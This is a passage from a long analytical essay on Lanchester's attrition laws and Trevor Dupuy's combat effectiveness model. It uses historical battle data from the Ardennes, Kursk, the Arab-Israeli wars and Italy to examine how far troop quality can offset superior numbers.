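Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, combined each side's soldiers, tanks, armored carriers and artillery into a single weighted score. According to Stymfal, the linear law fit best. Ronald Fricker reworked the analysis in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), adding air sorties and data from the rest of the campaign, and found that neither law fit. In his best-fitting equation, a side's losses did not depend on the enemy's numbers. Yang, Deng and colleagues later tried to improve the square law's fit to the same campaign by adding variables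 for tactics and for the moment when the battle turned, but enough extra variables can make almost any law look better.

Studies of Kursk have not settled whether real battles follow the square law. In *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes found that a variety of Lanchester models fit the two battles about equally well. Stymfal adds that none of the basic laws fit well. In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), Lucas and Dinges preferred the linear law for Kursk after leaving out units that were not in combat and dividing the battle into phases.

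Part of the difficulty may be that the ratio of strength between two armies changes slowly within one battle. If one side has about twice the other's strength throughout, the battle's daily losses give little information about what would have happened at four to one.

### Air combat

Lanchester thought his square law should describe air combat. Horwood and colleagues tested this by estimating the power to which each side's numbers must be raised to give its fighting strength, which is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. For the Battle of Britain in 1940, they got 0.8 for the outnumbered British defenders and 1.3 for the German attackers. For the Pacific war, they got 1.3 for the Americans, who were mostly attacking, and 0.9 for the Japanese. In both campaigns, numbers helped the attackers more than the defenders, but far less than the square law predicts.

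This kind of work needs good records. Replacing actual German aircraft losses with the number British pilots claimed to have shot down raises the British figure from 0.8 to 1.5 and lowers the German one to 0.8. The pilots exaggerated most on days of heavy fighting, so large British formations looked more effective than they were.

The Battle of Britain figures are daily totals, which combine separate fights. Horwood and colleagues had the numbers and losses for 239 individual encounters in the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1967. American losses did not depend significantly on either side's numbers, but North Vietnamese losses to American F-4 fighters rose with the number of aircraft on both sides. Flying in larger groups therefore helped the F-4s shoot down more enemy aircraft but did not make them safer. The North Vietnamese did better to fly in small groups and avoid large encounters. Most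 encounters involved fewer than ten aircraft on each side, so luck played a large part.

Numbers may help less than expected partly because large groups are harder to coordinate. Nigel Ward, who commanded a British fighter squadron in the 1982 Falklands War, argued that a pair of fighters among 10 or 15 opponents can easily keep track of each other, while the opponents struggle to tell friend from foe. Some animals show a similar effect. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of fights between animal groups and finds that the larger group usually wins. In vervet monkeys, however, larger groups were more spread out, and spread-out groups were less likely to win.

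### Why battle records can mislead

All the comparisons between battles assume that kill rates are the same in every battle. Helmbold called this mistake the *constant fallacy*, as Hartley and Kruse explain in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model* (1989). Kill rates vary with training, weapons and ground, and if they also vary with the numerical odds, an analyst will mistake the effect of quality for the effect of numbers.

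The square law can appear to fit the data even if it is false, when battles differ in the effectiveness of the forces as well as in their numbers. Horwood and colleagues found that the only air combat data favoring the law came from a set of twelve Second World War campaigns. The effectiveness of each sortie also differed between those campaigns, so nobody can tell whether effectiveness or numbers produced the pattern.

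The same mistake can make the square law look false when it holds. Suppose that every battle follows the law exactly, but that armies outnumbered two to one fight only when their training and position make each soldier 2.8 times as effective as an enemy soldier. They would then lose about 71 soldiers for every 100 they put out of action. A *g* of −0.5 predicts the same ratio, so an analyst would wrongly reject the square law.

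Hartley and Kruse reanalyzed 175 land battles that Helmbold had collected, along with the Battle of Britain. The pattern lay about midway between the linear and logarithmic laws, which corresponds to a *g* of about −0.5. Helmbold had explained this pattern by keeping the square law and letting effectiveness change with the odds. Hartley and Kruse instead assumed that effectiveness does not depend on the odds, and concluded that a different law must apply. They acknowledged that the battle totals cannot show which assumption is right, but thought effectiveness was unlikely to vary with the odds in the way Helmbold's explanation requires.

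The outnumbered forces in battle records may have had better soldiers or better ground than average. A weak force in a poor position will usually retreat from a larger one if it can, and a commander planning to attack a strong position will try to bring more troops.

They would also help explain why the force ratio predicts the winner so poorly. Willard and Helmbold concluded that victory depended mostly on factors other than numbers, and Fain found that the force ratio was a poor predictor of success in the engagements she studied too. But if armies avoid most of the battles they expect to lose, the records will contain few hopeless ones. The link between numbers and victory will then look weak even if doubling an army would greatly improve its chances.

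Headcounts also mislead because many soldiers in a large army never fight. In *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, Kirkpatrick (2021) counted only the troops effectively engaged in Civil War battles. He found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers, so a side with twice as many soldiers in action had half the enemy's losses. Kirkpatrick takes this as evidence of the square law's limits, because a force's size matters less than its ability to get its units into action. But the square law (*g* = 1) predicts exactly this relationship. His result supports Lanchester's reasoning about the troops actually fighting, but undermines applying the law to whole armies.

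### Knights and ants

An experiment can avoid the constant fallacy by keeping the fighters' quality fixed while changing their numbers. In *Ant warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) started by doing this in the video game *Age of Empires II*. On open ground, a small force of Teutonic Knights, who are strong soldiers, could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen. On a map where water funneled the swordsmen into narrow gaps, nine knights could kill up to 70.

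If the open battle followed the square law and also involved nine knights, each knight was worth about 31 swordsmen, since (50/9)² is roughly 31. If the obstacles had turned the battle into a series of duels, the nine knights could have beaten about 280 swordsmen under the linear law. The actual limit was 70, which suggests that the obstacles removed only a small part of the advantage of numbers. The calculation is rough because soldiers with swords can't all reach the same knight even on open ground.

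The researchers then put 20 Australian meat ants in plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose one-on-one. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. As Lymbery and colleagues expected, fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. The experiment shows that terrain can protect a few strong fighters from many weak ones, but it didn't measure how large an edge the meat ants needed to win.

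### What happens to the required edge

If numbers count for less than the square law implies, an outnumbered force needs a smaller edge. If both sides give up after losing the same percentage of their troops, a force outnumbered N to one needs an edge of N^(1+*g*) for a draw under Willard's equation.

| Value of *g* | Edge needed at 2 to 1 | At 3 to 1 | At 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (square law) | 4 | 9 | 100 |
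| 0 (linear law) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| −0.5 (typical of Willard's battles) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| −0.91 (Johnson's mock battles) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last two rows are probably too low, because they are calculated as if the outnumbered forces in the records were no better, and no better placed, than their opponents. If those forces usually had some advantage, their results already reflect part of the edge they needed, and the rows leave that part out. If such advantages explain the whole departure from the square law, the law is correct and the edge needed at two to one is 4. The historical comparisons alone therefore leave a range of about 1.4 to 4 at two to one, and the range widens quickly as the odds get worse.

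Kirkpatrick's result suggests narrowing it by asking how many of the larger force can fight at once. Suppose 100 soldiers, all in action, face 200 under aimed fire. If all 200 can shoot, the smaller force needs an edge of 4. If only 100 of the 200 can shoot at a time, with the others replacing losses, the aimed-fire equations give a required edge of 3. If only 50 can shoot at a time, the required edge falls to 1.75.

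## How did Trevor Dupuy measure combat quality, and what did he find?

Dupuy predicted the result of a battle from each side's weapons and circumstances, and treated the difference between the predicted and actual results as a measure of combat quality. By this method, 100 German soldiers in the world wars were usually worth about 120 British or American soldiers and more than 200 Russians, and 100 Israelis were worth about 200 Egyptians. These figures depend on flawed data and a good deal of judgment, and a later test of the model supports them only in part.

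### The Quantified Judgment Model

Dupuy developed his method, the Quantified Judgment Model, in the 1970s. Taylor (1997), in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, describes how an analyst fills in the formula P = S × V × CEV:

1. The analyst gives each type of weapon a lethality score, then reduces it to allow for how widely troops spread out in that period. Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986), in their *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare*, estimate that an army of 100,000 covered about 20 square kilometers in Napoleon's time and 2,750 in the Second World War. Both sides get the same reduction, so it does not affect the comparison between them.
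2. The scores for all the weapons add up to the force strength, S. Some weapons count for less in certain conditions. Antitank guns, for example, lose part of their value if the enemy has few tanks.
3. The analyst adjusts for circumstances, V, such as terrain, weather, posture and surprise. Surprise can be minor, substantial or complete, which is a matter of judgment, and its effect fades over three days.
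4. Each side gets a result score, R, for its mission, ground and casualties.
5. The analyst divides the ratio of the two results by the ratio of the two sides' predicted power. The answer is the CEV.

*A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*, by Geldenhuys and Botha, gives a full set of numbers for Talana, the first major battle of the Boer War of 1899–1902. British troops attacked Boers who held strong positions on two hills.

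| | British | Boers |
|---|---|---|
| Force strength (S) | 26,916 | 8,056 |
| Circumstances (V) | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| Predicted power (S × V) | 24,271 | 12,691 |
| Result score (R) | 7.16 | 3.00 |

The British had more than three times the Boers' strength, which mainly measures weapons, but the hills cut their advantage in predicted power to a ratio of 1.91. Their advantage in results was 7.16 ÷ 3.00 = 2.39, so their CEV was 2.39 ÷ 1.91 = 1.25. The Boers' CEV was the reciprocal, 0.80.

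The British lost more than twice as many men as the Boers in this battle. They still rate as the better force because the result score counts their capture of the hills as well as casualties.

Geldenhuys and Botha also found that the method as Dupuy wrote it down is circular, because his definition of predicted power already includes the CEV. Taken literally, it gives the Boers 0.93 instead of 0.80. Leaving the CEV out of the prediction, as in the table, fixes this.

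### Germans, Russians and Israelis

Dupuy's best-known finding is that the German army fought better than its enemies in both world wars. The 1986 handbook puts the German CEV at about 1.2 against the British, French and Americans, and between 2 and 3 against the Russians. Dupuy and colleagues thought this was because the German army had organized and prepared itself more professionally, not because its soldiers were braver or more intelligent.

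Hartley and colleagues later used the same model on 56 engagements and battles. They got these average German CEVs, with the number of cases in brackets:

| Opponent | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 (10) | 1.23 (10) |
| United Kingdom | 1.22 (9) | 1.54 (9) |
| Russia or Soviet Union | 3.15 (9) | 2.85 (9) |

Most of these averages roughly agree with the handbook, except the American figure for the First World War. It implies that the Americans of 1918 were about twice as effective as the worn-out Germans they met, whereas the handbook rates the Germans above all the Western Allies in both wars. The Russian averages are less certain than the others. Records for single divisions were scarce, so some cases are battles between whole corps or armies that lasted many days.

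In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), an article published after his death, Dupuy gives an example from the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. A German tank corps advanced for eight days through some of the strongest defenses of the war, and he calculated its CEV as 2.4. The German offensive still failed, because the Soviets had large reserves and the Germans had no comparable ones.

For the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, the handbook gives the Israelis a CEV of about 2.0 against the Egyptians and 2.5 against the Syrians. The Jordanians were the most effective of Israel's opponents and the Iraqis the least. Dupuy estimated a British CEV of 2.5 to 4.0 against the Argentines in the Falklands in 1982, but he had not studied that war in detail.

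Units varied widely around these averages. Dupuy thought a few Allied units were as good as the best German ones. *Soldier Capability* (Dupuy and Hammerman, 1980) singled out the American 88th Division for its unusually high CEV against the Germans in Italy.

Dupuy and Hammerman also asked a group of military historians to compare 17 armies in pairs. The historians ranked the Germans of 1943–44 first and the Israelis of 1967–73 second, with the Iraqis and Syrians last. This ranking agreed closely with the CEVs, which gives the model some support because the historians did not use its formula. But they knew how the battles had ended and may have relied on the armies' reputations.

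### Why a CEV is not a loss exchange ratio

A CEV of 2 does not mean that a force kills two enemies for every soldier it loses. At the Battle of Austerlitz in 1805, 75,000 French troops under Napoleon beat 89,000 Austrians and Russians. The French lost 7,000 men and their enemies 27,000. Three different measures describe the French advantage:

- The loss exchange ratio was 27,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 3.9 to 1.
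- Each French soldier inflicted 0.36 casualties on average, and each enemy soldier 0.08. The ratio between these rates is about 4.5.
- The French CEV was 2.15. The model gave the French slightly less predicted power than their enemies (a ratio of 0.94), but their result was about twice as good (2.02).

The square of 2.15 is 4.6, very close to the ratio of casualty rates. Dupuy and colleagues found that this squared relationship held, on average, across about 200 20th-century engagements. If one army's CEV is 2, each of its soldiers inflicts about four times as many casualties as each enemy soldier. Dupuy built this relationship into Lanchester's equations for aimed fire and called the result the "new square law".

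To get a loss exchange ratio from a CEV, one also needs the odds. Suppose a force with a CEV of *q* faces an enemy with *N* times its numbers, and neither side gains from posture. Each of its soldiers inflicts *q*² times as many casualties as an enemy soldier, but there are *N* times as many enemy soldiers doing the shooting, so

enemy losses ÷ own losses = q² / N

A force with a CEV of 2 inflicts four losses for each one it suffers when the sides are equal in number, two when it is outnumbered two to one, and one when it is outnumbered four to one.

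In the two-to-one case, both sides lose the same percentage of their soldiers, since the larger force loses twice as many from twice the number. If both give up at the same percentage, the smaller force needs a CEV of 2. This is the same edge as the fourfold kill rate required under Lanchester's square law, because a CEV of 2 implies that each soldier inflicts casualties at four times the enemy's rate. Anyone who puts a CEV straight into Lanchester's equations as a kill rate will badly underestimate the better army.

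The rule itself is shaky, though. Geldenhuys and Botha found that Dupuy had published two versions of the data behind it, one with 11 points and one with 15, and had drawn the same line through both. Dupuy said that the factor for a defender's posture was between 1.2 and 1.6, but his own figures for the Battle of the Bulge imply 2.87. When Geldenhuys and Botha wrote out his equations in full, one side's rate of loss depended on its own deadliness and not on the enemy's, which makes no sense, and they rejected the new square law.

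The 1986 handbook is also inconsistent about how the CEV relates to casualties. One chapter describes the ability to inflict casualties as almost directly proportional to the CEV, while an appendix describes it as proportional to the CEV squared. For the Israelis against the Syrians, the first version implies that they inflicted casualties at 2.5 times the Syrian rate, and the second at about 6 times. The German corps at Kursk, with a CEV of 2.4, inflicted casualties at 4.6 times the Soviet rate, which is closer to the square (5.8) than to the CEV. Dupuy and colleagues warned that single battles can differ a good deal from the average.

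### How much of a CEV is quality?

Because a CEV is whatever the model leaves unexplained, it includes the model's errors and omissions as well as quality.

Dupuy's analysis of the 1862 Battle of Antietam shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Robert E. Lee's 39,000 Confederates held the field against 89,000 Union soldiers under George McClellan. The model predicted a Union advantage of 1.4 to 1, but Dupuy scored the result at 1.16 to 1 for the Confederates, which gives Lee's army a CEV of 1.63. He could have credited the soldiers without changing the arithmetic, but he believed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, so he credited the generals and rated Lee 10 and McClellan 6.

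The CEV also reflects differences in supply. Niklas Zetterling, a Swedish military historian, pointed out in *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943* (1997) that the model counts guns but not how often they fire. In Normandy in July 1944, a standard American 105 mm howitzer fired about 41 rounds a day. A German study of the fighting in Russia suggested 13 to 22 rounds a day for a comparable gun. If the model counted shells fired, it would predict more American combat power, and the same results would give the Germans a higher CEV.

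Christopher Lawrence, who runs the institute that Dupuy founded, agreed in *Response To "CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943"* (1997) that a CEV includes logistics.

Dupuy's main defense was that the German advantage appeared consistently, whether the Germans were attacking or defending, with or without control of the air, and in victory or defeat. This is good evidence against the worry that CEVs are mostly luck, because luck should favor each side about equally often. It does not rule out errors that always favor the same side.

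It also doesn't address how the battles were chosen. Dupuy and colleagues estimated that the Second World War included 4,000 to 5,000 engagements between divisions. They had detailed casualty data for 200 and acknowledged that these were neither a random nor a representative sample.

The score for accomplishing a mission is another weak point, since analysts assign it on a ten-point scale with little guidance. Zetterling objected that the score depends on whether the mission was realistic. The American 36th Division failed to cross the Rapido River in Italy, but perhaps no division could have done it. In Belorussia in the summer of 1944, German units regularly received impossible orders. If the losing side in a war tends to ask too much of its troops, the score will underrate them.

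Lawrence conceded that the score was "very fuzzy" and that analysts sometimes had to guess a unit's mission. He kept it because he had nothing better and did not want to judge armies without considering whether they had achieved their aims.

An analyst can instead calculate the CEV from casualties alone. The newer version of Dupuy's model does this and then averages the result with the original kind of CEV. The two sides' averages are then no longer reciprocals of each other, so the analyst needs another rule to reconcile them. For a 1918 engagement at Medeah Farm in France, one rule gives the American attackers a CEV of 4.13 and another gives 1.58. Lawrence used 1.58, which followed the institute's custom and seemed more reasonable.

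### The argument over Italy

Dupuy's most controversial claim was that the Germans outfought the Western Allies. The American historian John Sloan Brown disputed it, and Dupuy defended it. After Dupuy's death, a second exchange drew again on the records of the Italian campaign, which had supplied much of the original evidence.

Zetterling checked Dupuy's figures for September and October 1943 against the German archives. Dupuy's researchers seemed to have used a rule of thumb that German corps and armies had their own artillery, but these had only headquarters staff. Zetterling estimated that this error roughly doubled German artillery strength in the figures. With fewer guns, the Germans must have fought better to get the same results, so he raised their CEV from 1.2–1.3 to about 1.4–1.5. He added that almost all the German divisions in southern Italy at the time were mechanized or parachute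 divisions, so the figure might not hold for the whole German army.

Lawrence accepted the correction but found an error in the other direction. The Germans did not report lightly wounded men who returned to duty from an aid station, while the British and Americans did. German casualty figures were therefore 17 to 20 percent too low by Allied standards, which made the Germans look somewhat better than they were.

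Dupuy's team set the bonus for defending by professional judgment, apparently before they noticed any German superiority. The Germans in Italy were mostly on the defensive, and Zetterling suspected that the bonus was too large and hid part of their quality. In his corrected data, their combat effectiveness value (CEV) tended to be higher when they attacked. Lawrence thought that correcting the bonus might lower the German CEV slightly, but in Dupuy's formula a smaller bonus would raise it, because more of the Germans' success would have to come from the quality of their troops.

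A year later Richard Anderson checked the records for the battle of Salerno and found that the Allied figures were less accurate than the German ones. In *More on the QJM/TNDM Italian Battles* (1998), he cut the American guns from 525 to 272 and the British from 321 to 168, but the German ones only from 394 to 342. This reduces the Allied advantage in guns from about 2.1:1 to 1.3:1, which makes the German performance less impressive, and Anderson guessed that the German CEV would fall somewhat. But the model also left out the Allied warships that shelled the Germans from offshore, and counting them would raise the CEV again.

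None of the three argued that the corrections would remove the German lead. But the corrections are as large as the lead, so a figure of 1.2 is better evidence that the Germans were somewhat more effective than it is of the size of their lead. The estimates of 2 or more against the Soviets and Egyptians could still show a lead with errors of this size.

The data for other wars have had less scrutiny. The 1986 handbook gives the average Arab force in 33 engagements of 1973 as 51,296 soldiers, against 14,593 Israelis. The Arab figure adds the Egyptian average (34,321) to the Syrian average (16,975), although the Israelis fought the two armies in separate engagements. The true average was about 25,400, so the Israelis in a typical engagement faced odds of about 1.7 to 1 rather than 3.5 to 1. The error is in a summary table and does not necessarily affect the CEVs.

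### Testing the model on smaller battles

The most informative test came in 1996 and 1997, when the institute wanted to use the newer version of the model for small units. Dupuy had built and checked the original mostly on divisions, and only one engagement in his data had fewer than 2,000 people on each side. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (Lawrence, 1997) reports the model's results for 76 engagements between roughly battalion-sized forces from 1918 to 1983.

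Various historians had assembled the data for other purposes, and a colleague ran the model while Lawrence judged the results. They did not tune the model to the battles, with the main exception that they multiplied all First World War casualties by four because they knew it would not fit otherwise. The institute sold the model, so this was not an outside test, but it published the failures in detail.

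In the first run, both sides had a CEV of 1, and the model predicted the winner correctly in 68 percent of the engagements. Always picking the larger side would have been right almost as often, since the larger side won 67 percent of the time.

For the First World War, the model was right in 57 percent of cases, which is worse than predicting that the larger side would win, since it did so in 74 percent. For the later engagements, the model was right about 75 percent of the time, and the larger side won about 64 percent. Scoring weapons and circumstances therefore seems to help modestly for the period Dupuy designed the model for.

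For the second run, Lawrence gave the model the CEV that the first run had implied for each engagement. The share of correct winners rose to 84 percent, and to 97 percent for engagements after 1945. The model still got 16 percent wrong overall, which is perhaps surprising, because each CEV was calculated from the result the model was supposed to predict. For the same reason, the improvement is much weaker evidence than the percentages suggest.

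Some of those failures came from the CEV itself. At Mayache Ravine in 1918, the model correctly predicted that the American attackers would win, but it overestimated German casualties. To correct the casualties, it applied a CEV of 1.5 to the Germans, which changed the predicted American victory to a draw.

Lawrence saw the circularity and wrote that the second run would be meaningless unless an army's CEVs were fairly consistent from one engagement to the next. By that standard the results are mixed:

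- After 1945, the first run picked the wrong winner in eight engagements. Seven came out right once the better-trained side had a reasonable CEV, usually about 2. Anyone could have guessed beforehand which side that was.
- US Marines usually scored higher than the Germans at Belleau Wood in 1918, as their reputation would suggest, but the size of the advantage varied a lot.
- American forces in Vietnam averaged 1.6 against the North Vietnamese army and 1.8 against the Viet Cong guerrillas, but from only three and six cases.
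- At Chaudun in 1918, the Americans needed a CEV of 2.5, which Lawrence called "outrageously high" and could not easily explain.
- In several British and Canadian attacks in 1945, which Lawrence (1997) describes in *Validating A Combat Model (Part VII)*, the attackers needed a CEV of 1.3. He suspected that the model was giving the bonus to the wrong side to make up for some other error.

The model thus seems better at identifying which army was superior than at measuring by how much. A CEV assigned after a battle is fitted to that battle's result, and it starts to explain results only if it also works for the army's next battle. The fairest test would be to estimate each army's CEV from half of its engagements and use it to predict the outcomes of the rest.

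Predicting a CEV for armies that have never fought each other is even harder. Hartley and colleagues tested 33 peacetime statistics, from electricity production to the number of pigs per person, to see which went with high CEVs. Measures of industrialization matched best, and from these they estimated that American troops of the 1980s would have had a CEV of about 1.75 against Soviet ones. But they had only six pairings of countries and wars, not counting two that compared Germany with itself. With so few pairings, some of the 33 statistics would have matched by chance.

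## How outnumbered have better armies been when they won battles?

In modern records, better armies often won when they attacked forces up to almost twice their size, but attackers outnumbered by more than two to one hardly ever won. In defense, some better armies held their ground against forces more than three times their size. The armies that won the famous upsets faced much longer odds than these.

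### Why famous upsets mislead

People remember the battles in which a small army beat a large one and forget the many in which the small army lost. Suppose armies outnumbered three to one fight 200 battles and win 10. If books describe those 10 in detail and barely mention the other 190, readers will think such victories are much more common than they are. Christopher Lawrence complains in the Dupuy Institute's *More Combat Results Tables from War by Numbers* (2020) that military history is often the study of exceptions, and his remedy is to count the routine engagements too.

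The Dupuy Institute's main modern database covers fights between roughly division-sized forces from 1904 to 1991. The figures below combine some of the rows in the institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) and leave out probes and other limited attacks.

| Attacker's numbers ÷ defender's | Attackers who won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 2 |
| 0.25–0.49 | 25% | 8 |
| 0.50–0.99 | 52% | 62 |
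| 1.00–1.49 | 62% | 133 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 66% | 108 |
| 2.00–2.99 | 81% | 97 |
| 3.00–5.87 | 73% | 124 |
| 6.06 and above | 94% | 36 |

Attackers who were slightly outnumbered won about half the time. As in the battle records discussed earlier, their commanders probably chose to fight when they had some other advantage. Of the 10 attackers outnumbered by more than two to one, only 2 won.

Outnumbered defenders did better than that at moderate odds. They avoided defeat in 36 of 160 engagements when attackers outnumbered them at least three to one, but in only 2 of 36 when attackers outnumbered them more than six to one.

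The results differ for older battles. In the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), attackers with a quarter to half as many troops as the defenders won 54 percent of the time. But the paper includes only 13 such battles over three centuries, and the same caution applies.

### The Arab–Israeli wars

A table that mixes many armies can't show how much quality matters, so it helps to compare armies that fought each other repeatedly. Lawrence does this for 51 engagements, most of them from the wars of 1967 and 1973, in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios in the Arab-Israeli Wars (1956-1973)*. He treats the Egyptian, Syrian, Jordanian and Iraqi armies as one group, although they probably differed in quality.

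The Israelis attacked 33 times and won 27. They had fewer troops than the defenders in 16 of those attacks and won 13 of the 16, or 81 percent. In the attack with the worst odds, 0.54 to 1, the defenders had about 1.85 times as many troops.

The Arab armies attacked 18 times and won 6. All 6 wins came in the 8 attacks in which they had at least 3.94 times as many troops as the Israelis. They lost the other 10, including six in which they had between 1.75 and 3.5 times as many.

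Combining the two sides hides this difference. In the pooled figures from the Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019), outnumbered attackers won 76 percent of the time, while attackers with about four to six times the defenders' numbers won 40 percent. Almost all the outnumbered attackers were Israeli, and most of those with a large advantage in numbers were Arab, so pooling the two sides makes larger attacking forces seem less likely to win.

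The win rates also depend on how an analyst decides who won. Lawrence scored each engagement mainly by whether the attacker accomplished its mission, and this produced two odd results:

- At Jebel Libni in 1967, the Israelis attacked with 3.6 times the Egyptians' numbers and advanced five kilometers. Lawrence recorded a draw, because the Egyptians had meant to withdraw and managed to do so. Both sides claimed victory.
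- At Abu Ageila in 1956, the Israelis had 4.57 times the Egyptians' numbers and advanced 15 kilometers in three days. Lawrence recorded a defeat, because their mission was to reach the Suez area in support of British and French forces, and the Egyptians delayed them.

These are the only two engagements in which the Israelis attacked at better than three to one, so by this scoring they never won with a large advantage in numbers. An analyst who looked only at the ground gained would count both as victories, which would raise the Israeli success rate from 82 to 88 percent and leave no unexpected failures at high odds.

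### Kursk and Kharkov

The German and Soviet armies fought many engagements around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, often on the same ground and on the same day. Lawrence considers the two armies roughly equally armed. Excluding limited attacks, German attackers won 96 percent of 100 engagements and Soviet attackers won 32 percent of 41, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios at Kharkov and Kursk, 1943* (2019).

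The Germans' success rate when outnumbered depends heavily on which attacks are counted. When they attacked with between 0.58 and 0.95 times the Soviets' numbers, they won 9 of 10 full attacks, or 90 percent. Including nine limited attacks at the same odds, none of which they won, lowers the rate to 47 percent. The first figure is a better guide to what happened when the Germans tried to break through. However, an attack can look limited because the commander called it off after meeting strong resistance, and leaving out such attacks would make the Germans look more successful than they were.

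Many engagements also have no recorded winner. The Dupuy Institute's *Average Losses per Day in Division-level Engagements on the Eastern Front* (2023) lists 68 Soviet attacks at Kursk, and analysts had not yet coded the outcome of 33 of them.

Too few battles were fought at the worst odds to support a conclusion. The only German attack with less than half the Soviets' numbers failed. Two of three Soviet attacks with 0.40 to 0.43 times the Germans' numbers succeeded, although Soviet attackers won only 2 of 11 when they were less badly outnumbered. The Eastern Front engagements are part of the main modern database, so these two Soviet successes seem to be its only victories by attackers outnumbered more than two to one. The Soviets won them despite usually fighting less well than the Germans.

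The clearest sign of quality is how differently armies perform at similar odds. The next table covers attackers with 1 to 1.5 times the defenders' numbers, and this time includes limited attacks. The American figure comes from the Dupuy Institute's records of the Italian campaign and covers odds of 1.22 to 1.49.

| Attackers and defenders | Attackers who won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis against Arab armies | 90% | 10 |
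| Germans against Soviets, 1943 | 88% | 34 |
| Americans against Germans, Italy | 42% | 26 |
| Soviets against Germans, 1943 | 19% | 21 |

In the main database, doubling or tripling the attackers' numbers from even odds raises their success rate by about 20 percentage points. The success rates of the German and Soviet attackers differ by 69 points. Among armies this unequal, quality predicted the winner better than numerical odds did, at least over the fairly narrow range of odds at which they usually fought.

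### Casualties when numbers were equal

Losses indicate the size of the difference in quality better than win rates do. The most useful engagements are those between sides of similar size, because the loss exchange ratio then needs almost no correction for the difference in numbers. The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* calculates the ratio in two ways.

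| Attackers, at roughly even odds | Engagements | Attackers lost per defender lost (average of the ratios) | Attackers lost per defender lost (from total losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviets, Kursk | 12 | 4.83 | 3.92 |
| Germans, Kursk | 21 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Arab armies | 2 | 4.91 | 3.87 |
| Israelis | 26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

On average, Soviet attackers lost almost five men for every one the Germans lost. German attackers were slightly outnumbered (0.93 to 1) and inflicted about two and a half losses for each one they suffered.

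An average of ratios gives a small skirmish the same weight as a major battle, so one fight in which a side lost almost nobody can distort it. Adding up each side's losses before taking the ratio avoids this. Calculated this way, the Soviets lost 3.9 men for every German lost when attacking and 3.7 when defending. The Arab armies lost 3.9 men for every Israeli lost when attacking and 3.6 when defending.

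The better army therefore inflicted casualties at about four times the enemy's rate in both wars. Dupuy's rule is that casualty rates vary with the square of the CEV, so this implies a CEV of about 2, close to his own estimates for the Germans and Israelis. The agreement is less impressive because he worked from much of the same data.

Attacking or defending made surprisingly little difference to the totals, given that defenders normally have the advantage of prepared positions. The difference is clearer in the larger set of 192 engagements at Kursk, where the daily loss rates imply that the Soviets lost about three men for every German lost when the Germans attacked, and about five when the Soviets attacked. The Germans had 1.44 times the Soviets' numbers when they attacked, so part of their success in those engagements came from numbers.

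Not all of the fourfold difference came from the soldiers. The Israelis controlled the air, for example, although strong Egyptian air defenses limited how much this helped in 1973.

### What does four to one imply?

Arab attackers won three of the seven engagements in which they outnumbered the defenders by between 3.5 and 5.9 to one. About four to one therefore seems to have given them an even chance, which is a rough guide to how many more troops a weaker army needs.

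Under the square law, the Israelis' kill-rate advantage at that point would have to equal the square of the odds:

4² = 16

If soldier quality explains all of this, each Israeli soldier put enemies out of action at 16 times the rate of each Arab soldier.

Dupuy's model gives a much smaller figure, because strength counts only in proportion and the defender gets a bonus for posture. The two sides are equal in combat power when

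4 × 1 × 1 = 1 × V × CEV

where V is the Israelis' bonus for defending. The bonus and the CEV must multiply to 4, so a bonus of 2 leaves a CEV of 2. Both are plausible. The bonus is within Dupuy's range, and he estimated the Israeli CEV against the Egyptians at 1.75 in 1967 and 1.98 in 1973.

The figures of 16 and 2 measure different things. The 16 is a ratio of kill rates and includes any benefit from the defenders' position. The 2 is a CEV, which excludes the effect of position, and it corresponds to a ratio of about 4 in casualty rates.

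The casualty records can help decide between them. If every Israeli defender had 16 times an attacker's kill rate, Arab attackers with equal numbers should have lost about 16 men per Israeli. In the two attacks where numbers were close to even, they lost four or five per Israeli. That is much closer to what a CEV of 2 predicts, though it leaves little of the loss ratio to attribute to the defensive position.

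The losses also changed less with the odds than the square law predicts. Across all 18 Arab attacks, the attackers outnumbered the Israelis by 4.09 to one on average and lost 3.65 men for every Israeli lost. Under the square law, an army that brings four times as many soldiers of the same quality should cut its losses per enemy lost to a quarter, from about 4.9 at even odds to about 1.2. These results are closer to the linear law, under which an army outnumbered four to one needs an edge of 4.

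This comparison does not establish that the Israeli CEV was 2. A CEV of 3 with a bonus of 1.33, or a CEV of 1.33 with a bonus of 3, would fit the four-to-one threshold equally well. The threshold is based on seven engagements, and the casualty check on two. But the comparison does show that an army's success in holding off four times its numbers doesn't prove that its soldiers were 16 times as good.

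### Mock air battles over Nevada

Fighter aircraft have no hills or trenches to hide in, so air combat might be a cleaner test of quality against numbers than ground combat. The US Air Force and Navy ran two large series of mock air battles over the Nevada desert in 1977. *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) describes how these trials came about.

Congress ordered the first series, the Air Intercept Missile Evaluation (AIMVAL), to make the two services agree on a short-range missile. The Pentagon added the Air Combat Evaluation (ACEVAL) because it was buying expensive new F-15 and F-14 fighters and nobody knew how many Soviet MiG-21s each was worth.

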